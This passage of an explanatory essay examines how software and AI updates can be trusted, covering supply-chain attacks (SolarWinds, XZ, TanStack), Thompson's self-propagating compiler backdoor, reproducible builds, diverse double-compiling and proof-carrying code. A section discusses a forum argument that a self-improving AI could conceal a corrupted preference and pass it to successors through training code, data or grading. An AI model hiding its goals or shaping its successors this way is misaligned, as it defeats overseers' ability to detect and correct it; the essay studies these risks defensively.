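The courier's contractor also sent a travel-time model, whose weights can be signed like any other file. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as supporting models of any format and size. NVIDIA adopted model signing for its NGC catalogue that July. The tool's developers still classed the October 2025 release as alpha software (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025).

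Checking a model's signature confirms that the weights are the ones its creators signed, but training may have produced behaviour that they neither intended nor noticed. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore overstates the check when it describes it as confirming that a model is exactly what its creators intended.

The gap matters more for weights than for ordinary code. A buyer who doubts a signed program can ask for the source and read it, whereas Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights". A fuller record of how a model was made would help. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), works towards tamper-proof records of this kind.

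### Three malicious releases that passed

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the company's build system and installed malware that waited for an Orion build to start. The malware then replaced one source file with a backdoored version and restored the original when the build ended, according to a January 2021 analysis by the security firm CrowdStrike. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and shipped it as a routine update from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it before December, when the security firm FireEye exposed the backdoor after investigating a breach of its own network.

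Customers' computers checked the signature, which was valid because SolarWinds had signed the program after the attackers changed it. TUF would not have helped either, since this was the newest version and carried the right signature. Anyone reading the stored source code would have found nothing wrong with it. Rebuilding the program from that source on a clean machine would have revealed the swap, because it would have produced a different binary.

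XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for about two years and became a maintainer with authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that, on some systems, let the holder of a particular private key run commands through the remote login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to XZ, and reported it to a public security mailing list on 29 March. Few stable Linux systems had adopted the new versions by then.

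Jia Tan's signature on the releases was valid too, and nobody had stolen a key, because the attacker was the person the project trusted to sign them. Part of the malicious code was in the release files but missing from the public source repository, so a provenance check might have exposed the difference. But Jia Tan could also change the repository and could have put all the code there. Requiring a second person to approve each change would have been a bigger obstacle, although XZ's only other maintainer was an overstretched volunteer. The backdoor also checked signatures itself, so that only the attacker could give it commands.

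TanStack uses npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, to publish popular open-source components for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within about six minutes. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory, reports that the packages stole passwords and keys from any machine that installed them. They also looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware.

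The attackers had no npm password and no permission to change TanStack's code. They proposed a change from their own copy of the project, and an automatic job ran the proposed code to measure its size. That code left altered files in a cache that the release process also used. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release process. The process loaded the altered files, and the attackers' code took the temporary signing credential from the machine's memory and published the packages.

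In this case, npm accepted the publisher's identity, the signatures were valid, and the provenance records named the correct repository and release process. The records were accurate because TanStack's real release process had run, with the attackers' code inside it. Unit 42 identifies these packages as the first malicious ones on npm with valid SLSA provenance.

Some reports said the packages had Level 3 provenance, but SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which does not require the service to isolate builds. A Level 3 service would have blocked the route through the cache. That is a fair defence of the standard, but Level 3 would not have stopped an attacker in Jia Tan's position, because it does not assure users that the source code was written with good intentions.

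A much simpler check would have caught the attack. The attackers' code broke the tests, so both release runs failed and the official publishing step never ran, yet new packages appeared on npm. TanStack had no alarm for this. An outside researcher reported the malware about 20 minutes later, according to the project's own account, which traeai's *Postmortem* reposts. In that account, TanStack admits that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

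Twenty minutes was still too slow for some users. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* describes how the attack reached the software company the same day. Outside investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users.

### What the courier learns from a valid signature

A valid signature on the planning module establishes the first of the courier's four claims, that the files came from the contractor it hired and nobody altered them on the way, but only if nobody else can use the contractor's key. That condition failed at TanStack. If the build service is sound, provenance gives some evidence for the second claim, that the binary came from the source shown. The courier still has no evidence for the other two, that the module does what the order asked for and that the system's goals are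 unchanged.

Checking the first claim is still useful. The chess agent needed the probability of an honest delivery to be above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Suppose its contractor is honest with probability 90 percent, but an impostor replaces one delivery in four. Without signatures, the chance that a delivery is honest is 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 percent, and the agent should decline it. If signatures expose every impostor, a delivery that passes is honest with probability 90 percent, and the agent should install it. Better signatures can't raise that figure further, because the remaining 10 percent is the chance that the contractor itself is dishonest.

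### Who guards the checker?

The courier's updater and its list of trusted public keys are software too. If the new planning module can write to the folder that holds them, it could add its own key to the list or replace the updater with one that accepts everything. The courier would still get the message "signature valid" with each update, but the message would no longer be evidence that the update was genuine.

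Sometimes an attacker can switch off the signature check without replacing any code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) describes a flaw in go-tuf, a version of TUF written in the Go programming language. go-tuf let the repository it was checking set the number of required signatures, so an attacker who had taken over the repository could set that number to zero, and go-tuf would then accept files that nobody had signed. Version 2.3.1 fixed the flaw.

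TUF cannot supply the first key by itself, so its specification requires client software to ship with trusted root keys and explicitly leaves securing the first installation out of scope. Sigstore depends on TUF, since its *Rekor v2 GA* announces that users will receive the new log's public key through TUF. Morphir builds its first root key into its command-line program or lets an administrator install one. In each case, the buyer must get at least one key, and the program that uses it, in a way the scheme does not protect.

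One solution is to put the first check where no update can change it. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes an update process that starts from a "hardware-based root of trust" and is designed to install only code that Apple has signed. On an iPhone, the first code to run is fixed in the chip at manufacture, so a malicious update cannot rewrite it. A mistake in that code is also permanent, because no update can fix it. The buyer still has to trust Apple and whoever made the chip.

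A self-improving system makes this harder because it may have good reason to improve its own updater. The courier firm could keep the updater and its keys on a separate machine that neither the scheduling system nor any contractor can write to, and have its own staff approve changes there. The updater, the keys and that machine would then be part of the firm's *trusted base*, the parts that must be sound for its checks to be reliable. The trusted base would also include the compiler that produced the updater, which the firm almost certainly got from somebody else.

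## Can a system trust the tools that build its code?

The courier's staff could read every line of the updater's source code and still run a harmful updater, because the machine runs the binary that a compiler made from that source. Reading the compiler's source as well would not rule this out, because another compiler, usually an earlier version of the same one, turned that source into a binary that nobody at the firm has read either.

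### A flaw that leaves no trace in the source

Ken Thompson addressed this question in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C. Suppose its programmers want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. They can't use \v in the compiler's own source yet, because the existing compiler would reject it. So they write 11 there, compile the source and install the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but each new compiler inherits it from the previous one.

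Thompson's corrupted compiler passed on hidden code in the same way. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password as well as the real one. When it compiled the compiler, it inserted the code for both changes into the new binary. Thompson could then delete everything suspicious from the source, because compiling the clean source with the corrupted binary produced another corrupted binary.

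Ken Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have planted the flaw in an assembler or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and that such a flaw gets harder to find at each lower level.

Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force document he could no longer trace. It was a 1974 study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) quotes their warning that a trap door in the Multics compiler for the language PL/I could survive recompilation because the compiler was itself written in PL/I.

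In 2023 the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes running it on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The code consisted of 99 lines and a 20-line script, in files dated June 1975. The clean compiler's binary was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one's was 12,918. When Cox used the corrupted compiler to compile the clean source, the result was again 12,918 bytes. He then rebuilt the login program from clean source and logged in as the administrator with the secret password.

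Accounts differ on what happened when Thompson let another group at Bell Labs copy the compiler. Wheeler writes that nobody ever detected the attack. Cox compared several accounts and concludes that a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself, and that the group noticed this and eventually ended up with a clean compiler. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the mechanism without finding out what it was. These accounts are easy to reconcile if the group saw the symptom but never learned the cause. The bug helped the group, and a more careful attacker might not make the same mistake.

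Courant, Lepiller and Scherer (2022) did not know of any real attack of this self-copying kind. They had heard of two accidental bugs that survived from one compiler binary to the next in the same way, so such a flaw can arise without an attacker. Wheeler describes a real attack on compilers, the virus Win32.Induc, discovered in 2009. It altered compilers for the language Delphi so that every program they compiled carried the virus.

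The obvious remedies for a corrupted compiler don't work well. A modern compiler is too large and changes too often for people to compare its binary with its source by hand. A firm that accepts only source code and compiles everything itself still needs a compiler, which may be the corrupted one. Ordinary tests are very unlikely to reveal hidden code that acts on only a few inputs. Inspection tools may be corrupted too. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also corrupted the disassembler, which displays a binary in a more readable form.

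### Rebuilding the same binary somewhere else

A simpler problem arises when the compiler is sound but an intruder adds code on the contractor's build machine, as happened at SolarWinds. *Reproducible builds* can expose this. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build instructions and build environment gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. Three outsiders could compile the contractor's published source on their own machines and compare hashes. If their binaries match but the contractor's differs, the courier should not install it. If all four match, an intruder would have had to tamper with all four machines or with something they share.

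Bitcoin's main program adopted the practice in 2011, so users could check that nobody had altered it to steal their money. The Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities, followed two years later.

Two builds of the same code can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, usually because the build process copies something irrelevant into the binary. Two of Cox's compilers differed at first only because each contained the name of its own source file. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) counted 422 documented causes of differences, of which 30 percent involved dates and times, 17 percent randomness and 16 percent file locations.

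Drexel and the other two researchers also set up a server to rebuild the official packages of Arch Linux, a Linux operating system. Every five minutes, the server checked for new packages, rebuilt them and published whether the results matched the official versions. This helped the researchers find two faults in important software. The first affected 16 packages related to Certbot, which websites use to obtain the certificates that secure their connections. The build instructions specified one version of a component, but the official packages had been built with another. The second was a timestamp in fwupd, a program that updates the built-in software of devices. The researchers submitted a fix, which fwupd's developers accepted.

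Neither fault was malicious, but both mattered for security. If a package already fails to match for an innocent reason, the test cannot reveal a malicious change to it, because the result would be the same failure. According to the study, 75.8 percent of Arch packages were reproducible in November 2023, compared with 95.2 percent for Debian, another version of Linux.

Debian has since made reproducibility a requirement. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced in May that Debian's software would block two kinds of packages from the next release: new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible. Debian still allows exceptions, and it does not yet remove older packages that have never been reproducible. In *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, Levsen (2026) reports that 97.2 percent of packages for ordinary PC processors in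 that next release, called forky, were reproducible, as were 98.3 percent of packages that run on any processor.

Those figures come from repeating Debian's own build process as closely as possible. An older set of tests deliberately varies the conditions to find what might cause differences. In those tests, Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates much of this work, reports 95.4 percent for forky on the same PC processors. The first kind of test is more relevant to the courier, who wants to know whether the offered binary came from the offered source. Levsen counts only five or six services that rebuild Debian packages and asks for more, since users shouldn't have to rely on one person's word.

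Results are much worse for Python, the language most AI software is written in. Jens Dietrich and colleagues, whose work Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises, studied 12,180 popular Python releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. Only 15.4 percent of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1 percent of the other's were identical to the published files. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can show to be harmless, and it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds whose source matched. This makes the check far more useful, but the buyer has to trust the program's rules about what is harmless, whereas comparing two files bit for bit requires almost no trust.

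Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Another study in the same summary covered 18,904 versions of Android apps that had once been reproducible. Of these, 83 percent could still be rebuilt, and 94 percent of those still matched, so about 78 percent passed overall. Most failures happened because a component needed for the build was no longer available. A self-improving system that may need to re-examine an old version of itself should therefore keep the old tools and components as well as the source.

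Even a perfect score would not rule out Thompson's attack. Drexel and colleagues point out that if every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same malicious binary.

### Compiling the compiler twice

In 1998, the engineer Henry Spencer suggested a test for corrupted compilers in a short online post. Wheeler identified the test's assumptions, proved that it works when they hold, and gave the first public demonstrations. The method, called *diverse double-compiling*, needs a second compiler that came from somewhere else.

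Suppose the courier has a compiler binary A and source code S, and the supplier says that the compiler described by S produces A when it compiles S. Let T be the second compiler. The test goes as follows.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be A again. If it isn't, the courier is probably missing some detail of how the supplier built A, and should find it before going on.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
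3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will look very different from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But B is still a translation of S, so if T is sound, B behaves as S describes. An honest A is the output of a compiler that behaves as S describes, working on S. C is exactly that too, so the two should be identical. Writing c(*s*, *k*) for the result of compiling source *s* with compiler *k*, the test is whether

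A = c(S, c(S, T))

Thompson's compiler would pass the first step, since it produces the same 12,918 bytes from the clean source every time. It would fail the last step because a sound T would never insert the hidden code, so C would be the clean binary of 10,724 bytes.

Many real compilers are built with an older version that has different source code. In that case, the second step compiles the older version's source and the third step compiles the new version's. Anyone checking that the compiler is harmless then has to read both sources.

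The most important assumption is that T does not carry the same attack as A. If both insert the same hidden code when they compile S, C will match A and the test will pass. T must also give the programming language the meaning that S relies on, and the compiler that S describes must always produce the same output from the same input. The machine that runs the test, the program that compares the files and the courier's copies of A and S must also be sound, so they belong to the trusted base.

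T can be extremely slow, needs to compile only one program, and could even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. Somebody could write T just for this test and keep it secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for it. Cox adds that the tester doesn't need to know in advance which of the two compilers is suspect, because a match means that both are clean or that both are corrupted in the same way.

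If the courier abandoned A and used T for everything, an attacker would need to corrupt only T. With the test, the attacker has to corrupt A and every second compiler that anybody uses to check it. T may also be too slow or too limited for daily work.

### What happened when people tried it

Wheeler's first demonstration used the Tiny C Compiler, or tcc, with the GNU C compiler, GCC, as the second compiler. The binaries did not match at first, and he eventually traced the differences to two innocent causes. One was a bug in how tcc handled certain small numbers. The other was that tcc stored a 10-byte number in a 12-byte space without clearing the other two bytes. After he corrected both, the binaries were identical. The experiment showed that the procedure works, but it could not have exposed an attack that came from GCC, because GCC had also built the original tcc.

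The second and third demonstrations used two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted, which another researcher had written to study Thompson's attack. Both could compile the correct source and reproduce themselves, so the first step of the test did not distinguish them. The result of the full test matched the correct compiler but not the corrupted one. The differences between the binaries also revealed the attack, because they included code that looked for a login program, which an uncorrupted compiler would not need.

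In the fourth test, Wheeler checked GCC itself, using an Intel compiler as the second compiler. He had hoped to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, another version of Linux, but Fedora had not kept enough information to rebuild it, so he tested a fresh build of an old version, GCC 3.0.4. Again, the results did not match at first. According to the build instructions, GCC rebuilt itself completely, but the build actually copied one library from the previous stage, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. Once this was corrected, the results matched exactly. This showed that the method can handle a large industrial compiler, but not that the GCC binaries people were using at the time were clean.

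Courant and colleagues later applied the test to a compiler binary that people did use, the one supplied with version 4.07 of the language OCaml. No independent OCaml compiler was available, so they made one in two parts. They wrote a simple interpreter, a program that runs OCaml code directly, in a small subset of OCaml. Then they wrote a compiler for that subset in the language Scheme. The final version took about two months of one person's work. It ran the OCaml compiler 27,500 times more slowly than normal, but the whole process finished in under four hours, and the binaries matched. The result depends on the Scheme and C tools they used, though an attacker would have had to rig those tools in advance for an OCaml implementation that did not yet exist.

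The test has to be repeated if the system keeps changing. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts malicious code into one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. If the malicious version compiles the clean source, the resulting binary can still be corrupt, and a reviewer who compares only the first and last sources will miss the attack. He recommends testing every release before anyone uses it to build another, or at least testing at unpredictable times.

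### Starting from something small enough to read

*Bootstrapping* tries to remove the suspect binary. It starts with a *seed*, a program small enough for people to check by hand. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool from readable source code, that tool builds the next, and so on up to a modern compiler.

The path to GCC that Courant and the other two researchers describe begins with GNU Mes, which consists of two small programs, a Scheme interpreter written in C and a simple C compiler written in Scheme. Mes can build tcc, which can build GCC 4.7, an old version written in C, which can then build newer versions. Rust has a path through a separate compiler written in C++, which can build the Rust release of November 2019. Each release then builds the next in about three hours, so reaching the version current in early 2022 would take a day or two. Nobody had found a complete path for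 Haskell's main compiler.

In 2022 these paths still needed some binaries that nobody could easily read. A year later, the Guix project, which develops a version of Linux built around this idea, announced a path that begins with a 357-byte program, although a much larger Scheme binary was still needed to run the process. Users must also still trust the hardware and the operating system that runs the first steps.

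Compiler designers can make such paths easier. The compiler for Go, a language that Thompson helped to create, is written in Go, but its developers never require a version to compile itself. Each version can be built from an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. Anyone can repeat this chain of builds, which can expose a change that exists only in a Go binary. The C compiler used to start the chain must still be checked separately.

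### A number that source and binary share

Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that diverse double-compiling always assumes one trustworthy compiler. A mathematical proof that a compiler is correct doesn't help if somebody has corrupted the compiler's binary. They propose calculating one number from a program's source code and another from its binary, by fixed rules, and checking that the two are equal.

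The logician Kurt Gödel used numbers of this kind in the 1930s. Suppose *a* has the code 4, the plus sign 3 and *b* 7. The first symbol of an expression becomes a power of 2, the second a power of 3 and the third a power of 5, since these are the first three prime numbers. Then

*a* + *b* → 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

while *b* + *a* gives 2⁷ × 3³ × 5⁴ = 2,160,000. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the expression from the number.

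Silva and Pereira's compiler, Charon, extends this to whole programs. For example, a "return" statement in the source has the number 19, and so does the pair of machine-like instructions that carries it out. They sketch proofs that an honest translation never changes a program's number and that two different low-level programs never have the same number. If a corrupted compiler added even one instruction, the numbers would differ.

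Charon handles only a small part of C, without recursion or the direct manipulation of memory addresses that most large C programs rely on. It also requires the binary to contain every statement of the source in the original order. Ordinary compilers delete and rearrange statements to make programs faster, so even their untampered output would fail. The courier would also still need a sound program to calculate the numbers. That program could be much simpler than a compiler, and so easier to check or rewrite independently, but a compiler would have produced it too.

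### When the source itself is bad

All of these methods test the second of the courier's four claims, that the binary came from the source shown. A match makes it worthwhile for the courier to read the source, because the binary contains nothing else, but the source itself could still be malicious. If the whole XZ backdoor had been in the public repository, every rebuild would have matched.

Reading the source catches some attacks. Wheeler recounts that InterBase database versions released from 1994 to 2001 had a hidden account with a fixed password that gave complete control. After the company published the source in July 2000, outside developers found the account within six months. But an attacker can write source that looks innocent. In 2003 somebody tried to add two lines to the core of Linux that used a single equals sign where a reader would expect a double one, so what looked like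 a comparison actually set a value. The project's change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy before anyone had to spot the missing character.

The same limit applies to the courier's penalty for late parcels. If the contractor changes the penalty from 20 to 10 in the source code, a reproducible build will produce a program that uses 10.

### Could a self-improving AI carry such a flaw through its versions?

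A post on an AI safety forum argues that Thompson's attack could work on an AI that produces its own successors. A compiler turns source code into the next compiler, and a self-improving AI likewise turns data or instructions into the next AI. If the present version is corrupt, it could pass the corruption on even when everything people feed into it is clean.

In the post's example, a tester asks a model what kind of future it values, and the model answers that it likes suffering. The tester marks the answer as very bad, and the next version gives a better one. The new version may have lost the old preference, or it may have kept it along with a tendency to hide it and to pass both on. According to the post, nobody could tell which had happened by inspecting or testing the new version, so nobody could fully trust any correction to such an AI.

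For ordinary code, the post goes too far in repeating Thompson's view that the only remedy is to write everything yourself. Wheeler had demonstrated another remedy years before. The comparison is also imperfect for trained models. Thompson's compiler could corrupt its successor because it wrote the successor's binary. When people train a model on feedback, the model supplies only the answers, and a separate training program changes the weights. The training program therefore has the compiler's role, and the model is closer to the login program.

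The danger grows as the model takes over more of the work. A model that writes the training program, generates the training data or decides which answers are good can influence its successor. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so the first route already exists, although people and automated reviewers can examine that code.

One reader objected that an AI would rebuild itself from scratch to remove any such flaw, and would know about the danger from reading posts about it. Whether that works depends on where the flaw is. If a contractor's compiler is corrupt but the AI still has the right goals, the AI has good reason to rebuild and can do so by bootstrapping. It would have to start from a seed that the suspect compiler had not produced, because recompiling everything with the same tools would not remove the flaw.

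If the flaw has already changed the AI's goals, the objection fails, because the AI has no reason to restore the old ones. The owner would have to order the rebuild and carry it out with tools the AI had not supplied.

Other readers doubted that an AI would bother to check its tools. One argued that an AI that used computing power for anything except its assigned task would be replaced by one that didn't. The OCaml check is evidence against this, at least for compilers, since it took two months of work and four hours of computing, far less than developing a large AI model takes. A reader who builds autonomous machines made the better point that most improvements change the neural networks but not the underlying device drivers and operating system, because changes there bring little benefit and usually break something. A flaw in those lower layers could therefore go unnoticed for years. But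 software that rarely changes also takes less work to check, because one thorough examination remains valid for longer.

### What is lost when the product is a trained network

Suppose the AI's owner does rebuild everything, and the new version is a neural network. The owner can still use reproducible builds and double-compiling for the training program, since it is ordinary software. The weights it produces are harder to check, for three reasons.

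First, the owner would learn much less from a match. People can learn what a compiler does by reading its source, but someone who had read all of a network's training data and its training program would still not know how the network behaves.

Repeated training runs also rarely produce identical weights, even when no one has tampered with them. Training usually starts from random numbers and divides the arithmetic among many processors, whose timing can change the last digits of a result. An owner can control some of this variation and check a training run by repeating it, but an exact match is much harder to get than with a compiler.

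The third loss is double-compiling itself, which works because the source code determines what the first result must do, whichever compiler produced it. Nothing comparable determines what a model must do when it helps train another. If the owner trained a successor using one model to grade the training answers, then repeated the process with a different grader, the two successors would differ even if both graders were honest, so a mismatch would not reveal an attack.

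Training a new network "from scratch" therefore has to mean more than starting with random weights. The new network could still acquire the old model's flaw if the old model chose the data, wrote the training program or graded the answers. The owner can check the program with the methods above, but can only be sure the old model hasn't influenced the data and grades by getting them from somewhere else.

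## Can a contractor prove that a change is harmless?

After confirming that the binary matches the source, the courier still has to check whether the planning module does what the order asked for and leaves the system's goals unchanged. The firm's staff could read the source, but they might miss a line that an attacker wrote to look harmless. The contractor knows the code best, but the courier can normally rely on its assurances only if the contractor is honest. But anyone can check a mathematical proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

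### A policy, a proof and a small checker

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a method in which the recipient of software publishes a *safety policy* that defines what outside code may do and under what conditions. The supplier proves that its binary obeys the policy and sends the proof with the binary. The recipient then checks the proof with a small program. If the proof is valid, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes without monitoring it.

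Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) has a simple example. An operating system keeps a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a data value. Users can install code that works on their own entry. The code may read both numbers, but it may change only the data value, and only if the tag is not zero. A program that obeys this policy could have four instructions:

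1. Load the tag into register r1, a small storage slot in the processor.
2. If r1 is zero, skip the next instruction.
3. Write a new data value.
4. Return.

The recipient's software works backwards through the binary to calculate what must be true for every step to be allowed. Returning requires nothing. Instruction 3 requires permission to write the data value, and because of instruction 2, the program needs that permission only when r1 is not zero. Instruction 1 requires permission to read the tag, and it makes r1 equal to the tag. The whole program is therefore safe if

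may-read(tag) and (tag ≠ 0 → may-write(data))

The policy guarantees both parts, so the proof is very short. If somebody deletes instruction 2, the condition becomes

may-read(tag) and may-write(data)

This doesn't follow from the policy, because the tag might be zero. No valid proof exists, and the recipient rejects the program.

The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier because it calculates the condition itself from the binary it received. If an attacker alters the binary or the proof, the check will usually fail. If the check passes anyway, the code still obeys the policy, so the change is harmless by the recipient's standard. The recipient doesn't need a signature or the supplier's name. It also doesn't need to trust the supplier's compiler, because the proof is about the binary.

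The recipient still has to trust its policy, the program that calculates the condition, and the proof checker, and it has to trust the processor to behave as the policy assumes. These form the trusted base. Necula writes that a simple checker takes only a couple of pages of code, and the same checker works for many policies. Somebody still has to compile it, but a program that small is a good candidate for careful bootstrapping, which would be exhausting for a whole operating system.

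Necula and Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and choose which network messages to pass on. The recipient had to check each proof only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than equivalent filters in the usual system, which inspected each operation as it happened.

Finding the proofs was the hard part. The packet filters had no loops, but a program with a loop needs an *invariant*, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats, and somebody has to find it. Suppliers can make the proof easier by adding checks to the program. For example, a planning module could test every address before writing to it, so that the proof only has to show that the test is always there. Even so, Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one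 day produce the proofs as they translated the code.

### A machine that demands a proof before it changes

A safety policy limits what a program can do, but a self-improving system also needs to check whether a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The search program produces possible rewrites and tries to prove, for one of them, that

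u(switch now) > u(do not switch now)

Here *u* is the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's lifetime. When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the search program.

The right-hand side of the inequality is harder to exceed than the present program's value, because a machine that doesn't switch keeps searching. Suppose the chess agent's present program is worth 6 and a rewrite is worth 8. If the search is likely to find a rewrite worth 9 soon, waiting might be worth 8.5. The inequality is then false, so the machine waits. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows from this. If the axioms are consistent, the machine adopts a rewrite only when doing so is better than waiting for any alternative that the search might produce later.

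The machine need not calculate either side exactly. For example, it may be easy to prove that a change that doubles a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install, whatever the total reward is. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces > with ≥ and so accepts any change that provably does not make things worse. That version is closer to what the courier means by "harmless".

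Like the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues studied, the Gödel machine uses its present utility function to evaluate a rewrite, so it would reject a rewrite that gave it a worse goal. The realistic agent can see which option is best, but the Gödel machine has to prove it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must therefore ignore some real improvements because they have no proof, and it must ignore others because their proofs take more time or memory than it has.

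A proof can also show that a gamble is worth taking. If the axioms put the chance that a contractor is honest at 80 percent, the chess agent could prove that hiring the contractor has a higher expected value than carrying on, because 80 percent is above its threshold of 5/7. The proof would be valid, but it would protect the agent only if the 80 percent figure was right.

### Letting outsiders submit the proof

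In the original design, the machine finds its own rewrites. Orseau and Ring noted in a footnote that outsiders could also propose them, if someone first designed a protocol for this. An outsider would send new source code, perhaps with a proof that switching to it raises the machine's expected utility, and the machine could install the code after checking the proof. Orseau and Ring called this "a restricted form of external modification" because in their model the environment can overwrite the agent at any moment without the agent's approval.

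The restriction helps a system that hires contractors. The contractor does the hard work of finding the improvement and its proof, and the machine only has to check them, as in Necula's scheme. If the proof is about the delivered code and the axioms are accurate, the contractor's honesty no longer matters. With a perfect check like this, it would be worthwhile for the chess agent to hire a contractor with any nonzero chance of being honest.

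The protocol protects the machine only if contractors have no other way in. The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code on the build machine without submitting it for approval, so a customer who checked proofs would have needed to check the resulting binary. The protocol is also harder to apply when the new code will itself approve later changes, because the proof must then cover which changes that code will accept.

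The courier's contractor would have to prove that installing the planning module raises the firm's expected score, at minus 20 points for each late parcel and minus 1 for each kilometre. That depends on traffic, weather, drivers and customers, and nobody has axioms that describe them accurately. The courier could more realistically publish a policy like this:

- The module reads only the order list, the map and the travel times.
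- It writes only to the route table, and never to the settings or the updater's keys.
- It finishes within ten minutes.
- Every parcel is on exactly one van, and no van is over its weight limit.

A contractor could prove all of this about a carefully written module. The second rule would stop the module from changing the late-parcel penalty from 20 to 10.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can inspect every possible module and correctly report to the courier whether it will ever change the penalty. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

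Suppose the courier had a perfect inspector. For any program P, a contractor could write a planning module that runs P in a sealed-off part of memory and changes the penalty to 10 if P finishes. The module is harmless exactly when P runs forever, so the inspector's verdict would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so a perfect inspector is impossible.

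The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out proving interesting things about a particular program, though people sometimes read it that way. The courier needs an answer for only one module, and the contractor can write that module with the proof in mind. If the module has no instruction that can write outside the route table, it is easy to prove that it leaves the settings alone. If the contractor sends a module too complicated for anyone to analyse, the courier can refuse it without knowing whether it was harmful.

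The drawback of this rule is that the courier will reject some harmless modules. It will reject a stranger's fast and correct planner if the stranger can't supply a proof, and it will reject an improvement that works but depends on code too complicated to reason about.

Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. Limiting the size of the input or the running time makes many questions answerable in principle, but not necessarily in practice, because even a short order list can take an astronomical number of forms.

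### What the policy leaves out

A module could satisfy the courier's whole policy and still be subverted. It could put every parcel on a van, respect the weight limits, finish in time and never touch the settings, while sending one district's parcels out last every day. The proof would still be valid, because the policy has no rule about lateness or fairness between districts.

The courier could add a rule that the module must find the plan with the highest score. The contractor might prove that too, but the score depends on the travel times, and no proof about the module can show that a journey takes 25 minutes. The score is also only an approximation of what the firm wants. It ignores tired drivers and angry customers, for instance, and the firm probably couldn't write down everything it cares about. Most goals that people give to machines are incomplete in the same way.

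*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) distinguishes two ways a valid proof can mislead. One is that the proof may be about a mathematical model that differs from the real program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of the software that keeps copies of the database etcd in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which had little to do with etcd's code. In tests of several leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent for matching the real code.

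The other problem is that the proved statement may not be the intended one. In one example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI tool had to put into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool declared *x* to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

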